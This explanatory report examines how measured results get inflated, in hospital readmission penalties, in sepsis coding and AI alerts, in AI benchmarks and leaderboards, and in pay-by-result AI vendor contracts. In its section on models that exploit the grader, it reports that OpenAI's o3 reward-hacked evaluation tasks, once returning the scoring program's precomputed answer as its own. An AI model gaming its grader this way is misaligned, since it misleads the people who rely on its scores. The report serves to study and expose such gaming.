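The best evidence for a real improvement comes from *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021), which compared hospitals with stronger and weaker reasons to fear the penalty. Hospitals' responses to the penalty explained two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and deaths from heart attacks fell as well. About half of the response was better care, and the other half came from hospitals admitting fewer of the patients who came back. Better care therefore accounts for about a third of the total fall. Gupta's earlier working paper gave a higher estimate, attributing 55 to 60 percent of the decrease to quality.

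In the working paper, Gupta found that hospitals became much less likely to admit a returning patient when the admission could bring a penalty, but not when it couldn't. Better care before discharge would not produce this pattern, because it would not change how a doctor treats two equally ill people who have already come back. Gupta also found suggestive evidence that patients turned away this way were harmed.

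Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, doubt even the smaller effect. The penalty is zero up to a ratio of 1 and rises steadily above it, so if hospitals were responding to the penalty, the slope of later readmissions against the ratio should change at 1. They found little effect. They argue that nobody can reliably identify preventable readmissions and that many hospitals have little to gain by trying. About 53 percent of hospitals paid a penalty in each of the first five years.

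| Study | How it separated care from the rest | Share of the fall that better care could explain |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | Removed the growth in coded severity | At most 37% |
| Ody and colleagues | Used only nine diagnoses per claim | At most 52%, with a similar fall in comparison groups |
| Sabbatini and colleagues | Counted observation stays, with nine diagnoses per claim | At most 45%, with a similar fall for other conditions |
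| Gupta | Compared hospitals with stronger and weaker incentives | About a third |
| Ziedan and Kaestner | Looked for a bend where the penalty starts | Little that the programme caused |

The percentages refer to different periods and different falls, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Only Gupta measured better care directly. The others each removed one source of inflation, and the fall that remains may include general progress in medicine. Sabbatini and colleagues had already accounted for the claim form, so their correction adds to the one Ody and colleagues made.

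### Did the penalty cost lives?

Some patients may die if hospitals turn them away. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) studied 8.3 million hospital stays for heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia. Among heart failure patients, the death rate within 30 days of leaving hospital was already rising, by 0.27 percentage points between two periods before the programme. It rose by 0.49 points after Congress announced the programme and by another 0.52 points after penalties began. The last rise exceeded the first by about one death for every 400 patients discharged. Deaths among pneumonia patients followed a similar pattern, while deaths after heart attacks fell following the announcement.

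Most of the increase in deaths after discharge was among patients who died without returning to hospital. This would happen if hospitals were refusing to readmit patients, but also if more dying patients went home or to a hospice. The death rate after discharge leaves out everyone who died in hospital, so sending dying patients home earlier raises it even if no more patients die. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, a measure that includes every admitted patient, they found no significant increase beyond the existing trend.

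A second cohort study, *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization*, covered 2006 to 2014. Deaths after discharge rose throughout for heart failure and pneumonia, and the pace did not change when the programme was announced or took effect. Deaths in hospital fell for all three conditions. The evidence that the penalty increased deaths overall is therefore weak, but it may still have harmed the smaller number of patients whom hospitals declined to readmit.

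### Milder cases in the denominator

In Sabbatini and colleagues' figures for the comparison conditions, returns fell by 0.42 percentage points for patients who had been inpatients and by 0.12 points for patients who had been under observation, but by 0.76 points for the two groups together. The combined rate fell more than either group's because observation patients return less often, about 14 percent of the time against 19 percent for inpatients, and their share of the total grew from 14 to 21 percent.

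Whether that is a real fall depends on where the extra observation patients came from. If hospitals relabelled people they used to admit, the combined figure is right. If they began keeping people they used to send home, about half of the fall is due to dilution, and the penalty again shows a small benefit of about 0.3 points. Sabbatini and colleagues got nearly the same result using only comparison conditions in which observation is uncommon, so dilution probably doesn't fully explain it.

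Dilution is a bigger problem in sepsis, a condition in which an infection damages the organs. Hospitals report the share of sepsis patients who die, and the line between sepsis and a bad infection is partly a matter of judgement. A hospital might record 100 severe cases a year, with 30 deaths. If it installs an alert that leads doctors to record another 100 mild cases, with 5 deaths, its sepsis mortality falls from 30 percent to 17.5 percent (35 deaths among 200 patients). The alert has saved nobody, because the hospital already had 100 such mild patients a year under labels such as pneumonia, and 5 of them died then too.

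The death rate among all 200 patients is 17.5 percent in both years. If the alert had also saved three of the severe patients, the reported rate would have been 16 percent, and readers could not have known that only 1.5 points of the 14-point fall were real. Labelling only 26 of the mild cases would still cut the reported rate by 17 percent.

Something like this happened across American hospitals. In *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017) compared billing codes with clinical records from 2009 to 2014. They counted a patient as having sepsis in the clinical records if doctors took a blood culture, gave at least four days of antibiotics (fewer if the patient died or left for a hospice or another hospital), and found signs of organ failure, such as a sharp rise in creatinine, a marker of kidney function.

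| Change per year, 2009–2014 | Billing codes | Clinical records |
|---|---|---|
| Share of admissions with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% (not significant) |
| Sepsis patients who died in hospital | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Sepsis patients who died in hospital or left for a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% (not significant) |

Compounded over five years, the share of admissions coded as sepsis rose 63 percent, and the death rate among those patients fell 30 percent. A hospital could have reported the lower death rate as a success, even though deaths among coded patients rose by about 14 percent as a share of all admissions (1.63 × 0.70 ≈ 1.14).

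Hospitals could have produced this without inventing cases, because many real ones had not been coded. When physicians reviewed 510 full records, they found that the codes had caught only 32 percent of true sepsis cases, while the clinical criteria had caught 70 percent. About three-quarters of the cases identified by each method were correct. The bottom row of the table also shows that part of the fall in hospital deaths came from patients who went to a hospice to die, and a count of hospital deaths misses them.

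Coded counts of a condition can also fall while clinical records show it rising. In Hong Kong between 2009 and 2018, sepsis rose by 2.8 percent a year in clinical records, while counts based on codes fell by 2.9 to 4.0 percent a year, according to *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong*.

### AI alerts for sepsis

An alert is meant to get doctors to recognise more sepsis, so it changes the denominator. Clinical criteria don't fully solve this, because an alert that prompts a doctor to take a blood culture and start antibiotics makes the patient more likely to meet Rhee and colleagues' definition. They had a milder version of this problem with lactate, a blood test for organ failure, and left it out of their trend analysis because doctors were ordering it more every year.

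Few evaluations measure whether patients live longer. Of the 11 studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, only three examined how using an alert affected real patients. In one, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68 percent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60 percent without it. The alert changed what staff did, but patients would benefit only if the faster treatment reached people who needed the drugs.

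*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a before-and-after study of a deep learning model that alerts emergency nurses. The share of sepsis patients who received the recommended bundle of treatments rose by 5 percentage points, and the share who died in hospital fell by 1.9 points. That is a relative fall of 17 percent, the same as 26 mild cases produced in the invented hospital. The researchers adjusted for existing trends and for the mix of patients, which helps, but an adjustment can't remove dilution if it relies on tests and diagnoses that the alert itself prompts. Counting deaths among everyone who came to the emergency department with a suspected infection would avoid the problem, if staff decided who had a suspected infection before anyone saw the alert.

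The best-known system is TREWS, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System from Johns Hopkins University. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they didn't. Every patient in the comparison had triggered an alert, so the alert could not have added mild cases to only one group. But fast and slow responses were not assigned at random, and a 2026 systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, rates the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Well-staffed shifts probably respond faster and also lose fewer patients, which would make the alert look more effective than it is. Doctors may also respond faster to patients who are obviously very ill, which would make it look less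 effective.

Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, the company behind the system, according to Scientific American. Deaths are hard to miscount, so her stake in the company matters more for the choice of comparison than for the count. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared the system for sale, and HospiMedica's headline, *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026), presents the benefit as fact.

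Other alerts flag far more people than have the disease. When outside researchers tested the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, it caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. If doctors diagnose even a few of the other 88 percent with mild sepsis, the hospital's sepsis death rate will fall.

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes a trial in five Saudi hospitals that avoided the denominator problem. All 45 wards began with an alert that ran silently, and every two months the researchers switched it on for five more wards, chosen at random. The outcome was death in hospital within 90 days among all ward patients, whether or not anyone thought they had sepsis, so labeling more patients as septic couldn't change who was counted. Among about 60,000 adults, significantly fewer died with the alert on, according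 to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024).

This trial is the strongest evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives, but the alert followed a fixed rule based on three bedside signs and wasn't AI in the modern sense. The trial didn't count deaths after discharge. It ran from 2019 to 2021, and more wards had the alert in later months, so the result depends on how well the analysis separated the alert's effect from the pandemic's.

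Even death rates can make an alert look more effective than it is, if they were already falling. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a 2025 study of 718,000 patients in English hospital groups, found that the odds of death were 5 to 12 percent lower after hospitals introduced screening tools. After the researchers allowed for the existing decline, the reduction was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a tool.

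*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026), the newest trial, tested whether hospital teams do better on SEP-1 when a language model scores them in near real time. SEP-1 is Medicare's measure of whether patients with severe sepsis received a set of steps on schedule. Quick feedback may well improve care, but the trial's outcome is the SEP-1 score, which also rises if staff start recording steps they were already taking. Deaths among all patients in each group would be a useful check on whether care improved.

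### Tools that predict readmissions

Evaluations of these tools have most of the same problems as the penalty programme. *Patient Benefits in the Context of Sepsis-Related AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a January 2026 review, includes a hospital study in which 188 of 407 patients (46 percent) returned within 30 days before the hospital introduced a sepsis algorithm, and 96 of 381 (25 percent) did in a later period. In a second study, the rate fell from 36.4 to 28.1 percent. Neither study followed a fixed group, since the patients after the change were different people whom staff identified with the algorithm's help. The first study's starting rate of 46 percent is also more than twice the usual rate for Medicare's targeted conditions, and unusually high rates tend to fall whatever anyone does. This problem also affects contracts with AI vendors.

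The same concern applies to an app at Houston Methodist Hospital for patients with chronic lung disease, a condition Medicare added to the penalty programme in 2014. *The Role of Machine Learning in Predicting Hospital Readmissions* reports a 48 percent reduction in readmissions among patients the app had marked as high-risk, based on four facts that include how recently they were in hospital. Another review, *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, credits a commercial tool called Jvion CORE with a 21 percent lower readmission rate, after adjustment. An evaluator should check whether these figures include returns to other hospitals, emergency visits and observation stays, because a hospital that counts only its own inpatient readmissions will miss all three.

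Accurately predicting that a patient will be readmitted doesn't show that anyone can prevent it. Po, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, built a model from about 42,000 discharges at one hospital and pointed out that ranking patients by risk does not identify who will benefit from extra help. The highest-risk patients may be so ill that they will return whatever the nurses do. Po and colleagues tested how well the model predicts readmissions and did not claim that it reduced them.

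## What happens to benchmark scores when money depends on them?

Benchmark scores mostly bring AI developers money indirectly, through customers and investors. But a buyer can set a minimum score in a tender, and then a small error can decide who wins. Suppose the minimum is 80 percent, a model's true score is 78 percent, and the standard error (the typical distance between a measured score and the true one) is 2 points. The model would pass a single test 16 percent of the time, but a vendor that tested ten equally good versions and submitted the best result would pass 82 percent of the time.

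Sometimes a developer has a reason to prefer a low score. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. A very high score could mean extra safeguards and a later release.

Prize money can distort the test itself. To build Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that a question with an exact answer advanced only if several leading models got it wrong. An easy question with a wrong official answer could also pass, because models that answered correctly would be marked wrong. About 13,000 of more than 70,000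 submissions passed this filter. If only 5 percent of submissions had wrong answers and all of those passed, they would make up about 27 percent of the remaining questions.

Experts then reviewed the remaining questions but spent only a few minutes on each. The research laboratory FutureHouse later found that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology questions had wrong or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). The prizes rewarded questions that seemed difficult, and some seemed difficult because their answers were wrong. These errors lower the scores of good models.

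### The clause on artificial general intelligence

The largest known payment right tied to an AI achievement was in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to sell OpenAI's technology until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the later wording. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had set a concrete threshold. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

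Profit is a poor measure of what the charter describes. A company could earn $100 billion from models that fall well short of outperforming people, or build a model that meets the charter's definition and sell it cheaply. The profit definition makes more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay the early investors in full. People could still dispute whether it had been met, since the test was whether the systems *could* generate the profits, which is a forecast.

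OpenAI and Microsoft had different interests in whether OpenAI had reached AGI. According to TechRadar, a declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could make one. The new agreement that month, summarised by Microsoft (2025), required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided. Microsoft also held about 27 percent of OpenAI, so it would have gained from the same success that ended its share of OpenAI's revenue.

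An expert panel makes a false declaration harder, but OpenAI would still have chosen when to declare. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition had not changed. If the reported profit-based definition was still in force, the panel would have been judging a financial forecast.

In April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap (Microsoft (2026)). The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, read it as the end of the AGI clause. According to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, the share is 20 percent and the companies have not disclosed the cap.

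Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the April terms, which appear to stand in late 2026, had already ended Microsoft's exclusive access. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June, including the revenue share (Prior, 2026). A date and a cap are much easier to check than whether a model is AGI, and neither company now gains or loses revenue-share payments by arguing about how intelligent a model is.

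### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark scores are more precise than a declaration of AGI, but a developer can raise one without improving the model. The simplest way, which needs no intent, is to train on text that includes the test. Let $a$ be the share of unseen questions the model answers correctly, $q$ the share of the test it saw in training, and $m$ the share of those it answers correctly. Its score is

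$$S = (1-q)\,a + q\,m$$

If a model solves 60 percent of new questions and 95 percent of those it has seen, and it has seen a fifth of the test, it will score 67 percent. The extra 7 points are metric inflation, which shows up as a gap in accuracy between seen and unseen questions.

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each task gives the model a real bug report, and the model's fix counts if it passes hidden tests. The projects and the original fixes are public. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's model reproduced the details of one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

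A second sign is success on tasks that a model working honestly should fail. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 tasks that its older o3 model could not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most often, the hidden tests required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the bug report never mentioned. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the software's developers introduced in a later version. If memory explains all 31, it added 6.2 points to the model's score. Memory may also have helped on fairer tasks, where nobody would notice.

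Because of the flaws, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score only about 84 percent, assuming the other 418 tasks are sound. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent, so most further gains would have to come from recall or lucky guesses. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro.

Later in the year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and human reviewers judged 34.1 percent of the tasks to be broken. In about 9.4 percent of the tasks, the main fault was that the tests were weak enough for incomplete fixes to pass. Most of the other broken tasks, nearly 25 percent of the total, reject correct work or mislead the model. A programmer who failed all of those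 and passed everything else would score about 75 percent, 5 points below the best score. Unless the reviewers were too strict, the extra points must come from guesses, memory or skill at inferring what a project's maintainers wanted. Memory probably matters less here than in the older test, because OpenAI found far less memorised material and no complete copy of a fix.

### Tuning to the style of a test

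A developer can also train a model on material that resembles the test without including its questions. On Chatbot Arena, a website now run by a company called Arena, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks models using millions of these votes. A developer that hosts its own models receives the requests that users send to those models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7 percent combined.

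To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained versions of a model on the same budget, varying the share of training data that came from Arena. When that share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks, which is the pattern that tuning to a test produces.

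Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by a language model, so the result isn't reliable evidence about human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6 percent correlation with the main ranking. That doesn't settle the argument, because a correlation among models that nobody tuned to ArenaHard may not hold once models are tuned to it, which is Goodhart's point.

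Whether this counts as metric inflation depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure the preferences of Arena's users, a model that has learned what they like has really improved. But a company that buys the model to review contracts may see no improvement.

### The best of 27 variants

Singh and colleagues also found that Meta tested 27 unnamed variants on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish every result, so they could publish only the highest.

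Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, with a true score of $\theta$, and each measured score varies around it with a standard error of $\sigma$. A measured score is less than $1.95\sigma$ too high about 97.4 percent of the time. The chance that all 27 fall below that line is $0.974^{27}$, or about half, so the best of them is as likely as not to be more than $1.95\sigma$ too high. On average, for $N$ variants,

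$$E[\text{best score}] = \theta + m_N\,\sigma$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants it is almost exactly 2.

| Variants tested | Expected gain, in standard errors | Gain in points if the standard error is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 23 |

Ten points is a realistic standard error for a new model's score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069 with margins of about 20 points either way. A model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 percent of votes against its rival instead of 50, a difference few users would notice. But that lead can move a model several places, since four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

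Arena replied that the margins overlap and the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can publish only its best result benefits from noise. Arena has a stronger case against the paper's simulation. The simulation puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, says these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how widely scores vary.

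Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the formula's prediction of 14. For evenly matched models, the standard error after $n$ votes is roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, and the formula multiplies this by 2.25. So the gain is real, but for equally good variants it is much smaller than in the simulation.

Variants are rarely equally good, however, and the technical note argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. That argument is fair if customers get the variant that scored best, but according to Singh and colleagues, there was no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one on sale.

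When a developer tests several models and publishes only the best score, that score tends to fall as new votes come in. Arena used to publish scores once a model had 2,000 votes, counting those from private testing. It said it would mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A developer that tests exactly 10 avoids the label and can still expect to gain about 12 points at 2,000 votes by picking the best score. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones would halve that gain, and discarding the old votes would remove it. By the time the fresh votes arrive, the developer has usually published the announcement that customers and investors read.

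Both sides have an interest in this dispute. As they disclose, most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena depends on developers submitting their models. Arena says any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, under rules it published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in early 2025. Both claims could be true if few laboratories knew they could ask to test models privately.

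### Favourable settings and comparisons

A developer can also change how it counts success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They scored 100 percent under a rule that requires only one success in four, but averaged 85.8 percent under a rule that requires all four.

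Chance alone would produce most of that spread. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, independently on each try, gets at least one of four right almost always and all four right 89 percent of the time. All three figures are correct, and the buyer's task determines which one matters. The generous rule fits a buyer who can check four drafts and keep the best, while automating payments calls for the strict one.

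Developers can also choose how long a model thinks, whether it may use tools such as web search, and which rivals to list beside it and at what settings. These choices show up in footnotes and in differences between developers' scores and those of independent testers such as Artificial Analysis, which runs all models under the same conditions. Unstated settings are harder to detect, because an outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the developer's number was wrong or its setup was better.

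### Models that exploit the grader

Most of these routes depend on the developer's actions, but a model can also raise its own score by satisfying the grader without doing the task. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks and under 1 percent of its attempts at another. METR suspected that the model cheated more on the first set because it could read the whole scoring program there. In one case the model found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and returned it as its own.

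Weak tests can inflate a model's score even when the model uses no tricks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro found tasks whose tests checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passed. Complete and incomplete fixes get the same passing result on these tasks, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart.

Newer tests are meant to close these gaps. FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 programming tasks, grades whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks, gives no credit if the model breaks a rule while doing the task, for example by altering something it should have left alone.

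A language model that grades answers can favour those from its own model family. To limit this, Artificial Analysis divides the grading on one of its tests among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A vendor that used its own model as the only judge would be grading its own work, and its score could drop if another company's model did the grading.

### Fresh tests

The most direct check for contamination is a new test of the same difficulty, which is also how researchers detect inflated scores in schools. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI created GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new arithmetic word problems that matched GSM8K, a public set on which developers had reported scores for years. Accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, and several families of models did worse at almost every size. The models most likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to have the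 largest drops, while the leading models of the time had almost none.

Mislav Balunović and colleagues found a similar mixture in *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on mathematics contests soon after the organisers release the problems. They saw strong signs that models had already seen the questions from a 2024 American contest. The best models still did well on difficult contests held after the models came out.

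A private test stays useful longer than a fresh public one. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private material in its index of model ability to 40 percent to make the index harder to game. But to run a private test, the tester sends the questions to the developer's servers, as Arena does, so a developer could collect them if nothing prevented it. CritPt, a science test in the index, keeps its solutions private, which protects the most useful part.

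Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set of questions, created to measure whether models had overfitted to the public ones. Scale Labs reports no results on the private set. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released an updated version of the exam that replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. This improves the public exam but leaves fewer private questions for detecting overfitting.

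HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same exam, fixes a different problem, which is that faulty answer keys marked some correct answers wrong. Better keys could raise scores even if models stayed the same, because they count successes that the exam used to miss, much as a completeness effect does in medical records. But HLE-Diamond is public, and some of its questions may have been online since 2025, so a high score is better evidence that a model's answers are right than that the model worked them out.

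### Gains that inflation cannot explain

Some of the increases are too large for these routes to account for.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later score | Who published the later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3%, eight months later | OpenAI, for the best model from any developer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Under 10% in early 2025 | 74.2% in November 2026, with tools | Anthropic, for its own model |
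| HLE-Diamond | None | 68% in October 2026, without tools | Artificial Analysis |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% in November 2026 | Anthropic, for its own model |

The SWE-bench Pro figures show that a score can be inflated and still reflect a real gain. In the worst case, where the leading model passed every broken task and deserved credit for none, it would still have 46 points from sound tasks, twice the earlier model's entire score. Memory could also have helped on some of the sound tasks, but it would have to account for at least 23 of those 46 points to erase the gain.

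The two exam scores come from different versions of the exam and different models, so the exact difference between them isn't meaningful. An outside tester that doesn't sell models ran the exam without tools and got a score many times higher than the best from early 2025, and Anthropic's score is similar.

The gain on the Remote Labor Index is the hardest of the four to attribute to anything but real improvement. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as design or data work, that clients had paid people to do. A project counts only if the result is judged at least as good as the human professional's. The researchers keep most of the 240 projects private. A score on a test of this size has a standard error of about 3 points, so choosing the best of 27 equally good models would add roughly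 6 points by luck. The score rose by almost 39 points.

The jump appears in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of models it was selling. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, which gives the model more time to think and costs more, so a customer using a cheaper setting may see a smaller gain. The same table shows about 21 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own recent Claude Opus 5.5, so Anthropic probably wasn't trying to make a rival look weak.

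Private tests run by Artificial Analysis also show progress from one model to the next. On AA-Briefcase, which tests models on several weeks of office work based on thousands of files, GPT-6 Astra scored about 85 points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On this rating scale, that lead means the newer model should win about 62 percent of direct comparisons.

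## What goes wrong when an AI vendor is paid a share of the result?

A high benchmark score earns a developer money only if customers care about it. Under a pay-by-result contract, also called outcome-based pricing, the vendor's fee is calculated directly from the measured benefit of its software. The buyer may pay a fixed price for each case the software resolves, a percentage of the money it saves, or a sum that depends on patients reaching a health target.

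There is a good case for paying vendors by result, because it moves some of the risk of failure from the buyer to the vendor, which knows the product better and can do more to fix it. A buyer that pays for licences carries all of that risk, since it pays the same whether or not the software works. A manager at Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, told eCommerceNews Australia that the company is "only financially successful when the customer's service is successful".

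Paying an AI vendor a share of the result works as intended only if a vendor whose product did nothing would earn little or nothing. That depends on how the contract defines success and on the baseline, which is the estimate of what would have happened without the product. The vendor may be able to influence both.

### Customers who leave without replying

Intercom, another customer-service company, charges $0.99 for each chat or email conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. Under its published terms, a resolution is confirmed when the customer replies with something like "that helped", and assumed when the customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for more help. Intercom acknowledges that assumed resolutions include customers who leave because the answer frustrated them.

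The terms protect the buyer in some ways. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, if Fin notices frustration and hands the customer over, or if Fin's last message was a question rather than an answer. It also removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But the charge stands if the customer starts a new conversation, phones the company or switches to a competitor. Intercom also charges if a customer asks for a person but gives up while Fin is collecting the details it was set to ask for first. On the phone, where the price is $1.99, a call counts as resolved once the caller has heard one answer and the line disconnects "for any reason".

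A buyer could easily miss this, because *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a case study by Intercom's billing provider, Stripe, describes a stricter rule in which Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer worked.

Suppose an AI agent on terms like Intercom's handles 1,000 conversations. In 300 the customer confirms the answer, in 400 the customer leaves silently, and in 300 the customer asks for a person. The vendor reports a resolution rate of 70 percent and charges $693, or $0.99 per resolution. The buyer contacts the silent customers and finds that half of them had given up. The true rate is 50 percent, and each real resolution cost $1.39. That may still be much cheaper than paying staff to answer, so the buyer may be right to keep the software. But if the buyer cut its support staff to match a 70 percent rate, it would have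 too few people for the 200 silent customers who still need help.

Intercom loses $0.99 each time Fin correctly detects that a customer is frustrated and hands them over. Even if nobody programs the agent to ignore frustration, a vendor that tests several versions and keeps the one with the most billed resolutions could end up with one that is slow to hand customers over.

Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a stricter test for messaging. A conversation counts as resolved only after 72 hours of inactivity, and only if an AI evaluation confirms that the agent's response was relevant. But a relevant response may not solve the problem, and the check is part of Zendesk's own system. For an older version of its web chat, Zendesk lists events that make a conversation unresolved, such as the customer requesting a callback or replying that they still need help. All of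 them require the customer to act, except when the bot fails to understand the request.

### Patients who would have become cheaper anyway

When the fee is a share of savings, the baseline matters more than the definition. The simplest baseline is last year's cost, and it fails badly when the vendor's patients were chosen because last year was expensive. Part of a very high cost usually comes from a one-off event, such as an operation or a bad infection, so the same patients tend to cost less the next year whatever anyone does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If costs vary equally in both years and are related in a straight line, the expected cost next year of a patient who cost $x$ this year is

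$$E[\text{next year}] = \mu + \rho\,(x - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average cost of all patients and $\rho$ is the correlation between one year's costs and the next.

In a hypothetical health plan, members cost $10,000 a year on average, and the correlation between a member's costs in one year and the next is 0.5. The plan enrols members who cost $60,000 last year in a vendor's AI-supported care programme. Without the programme, they would cost an average of $35,000 this year. Even if the programme has no effect, the vendor can claim to have saved $25,000 per patient and collect $5,000 for each at a 20 percent fee.

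| True effect per patient | Cost this year | Claimed saving | Vendor's fee | Plan's true gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $3,000 to costs | $38,000 | $22,000 | $4,400 | −$7,400 |
| None | $35,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Saves $2,000 | $33,000 | $27,000 | $5,400 | −$3,400 |
| Saves $10,000 | $25,000 | $35,000 | $7,000 | +$3,000 |

The vendor has to save $6,250 per patient before the plan breaks even. A vendor that makes patients more expensive still collects 88 percent of what a harmless one would.

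The contract also rewards the wrong kind of prediction. If the vendor chose members who had cost $80,000, their costs would fall to $45,000 without its help, and its fee for doing nothing would rise to $7,000. An AI model that identified people whose costs will stay high, the ones a care programme might help, would earn the vendor less, because their costs fall less on their own.

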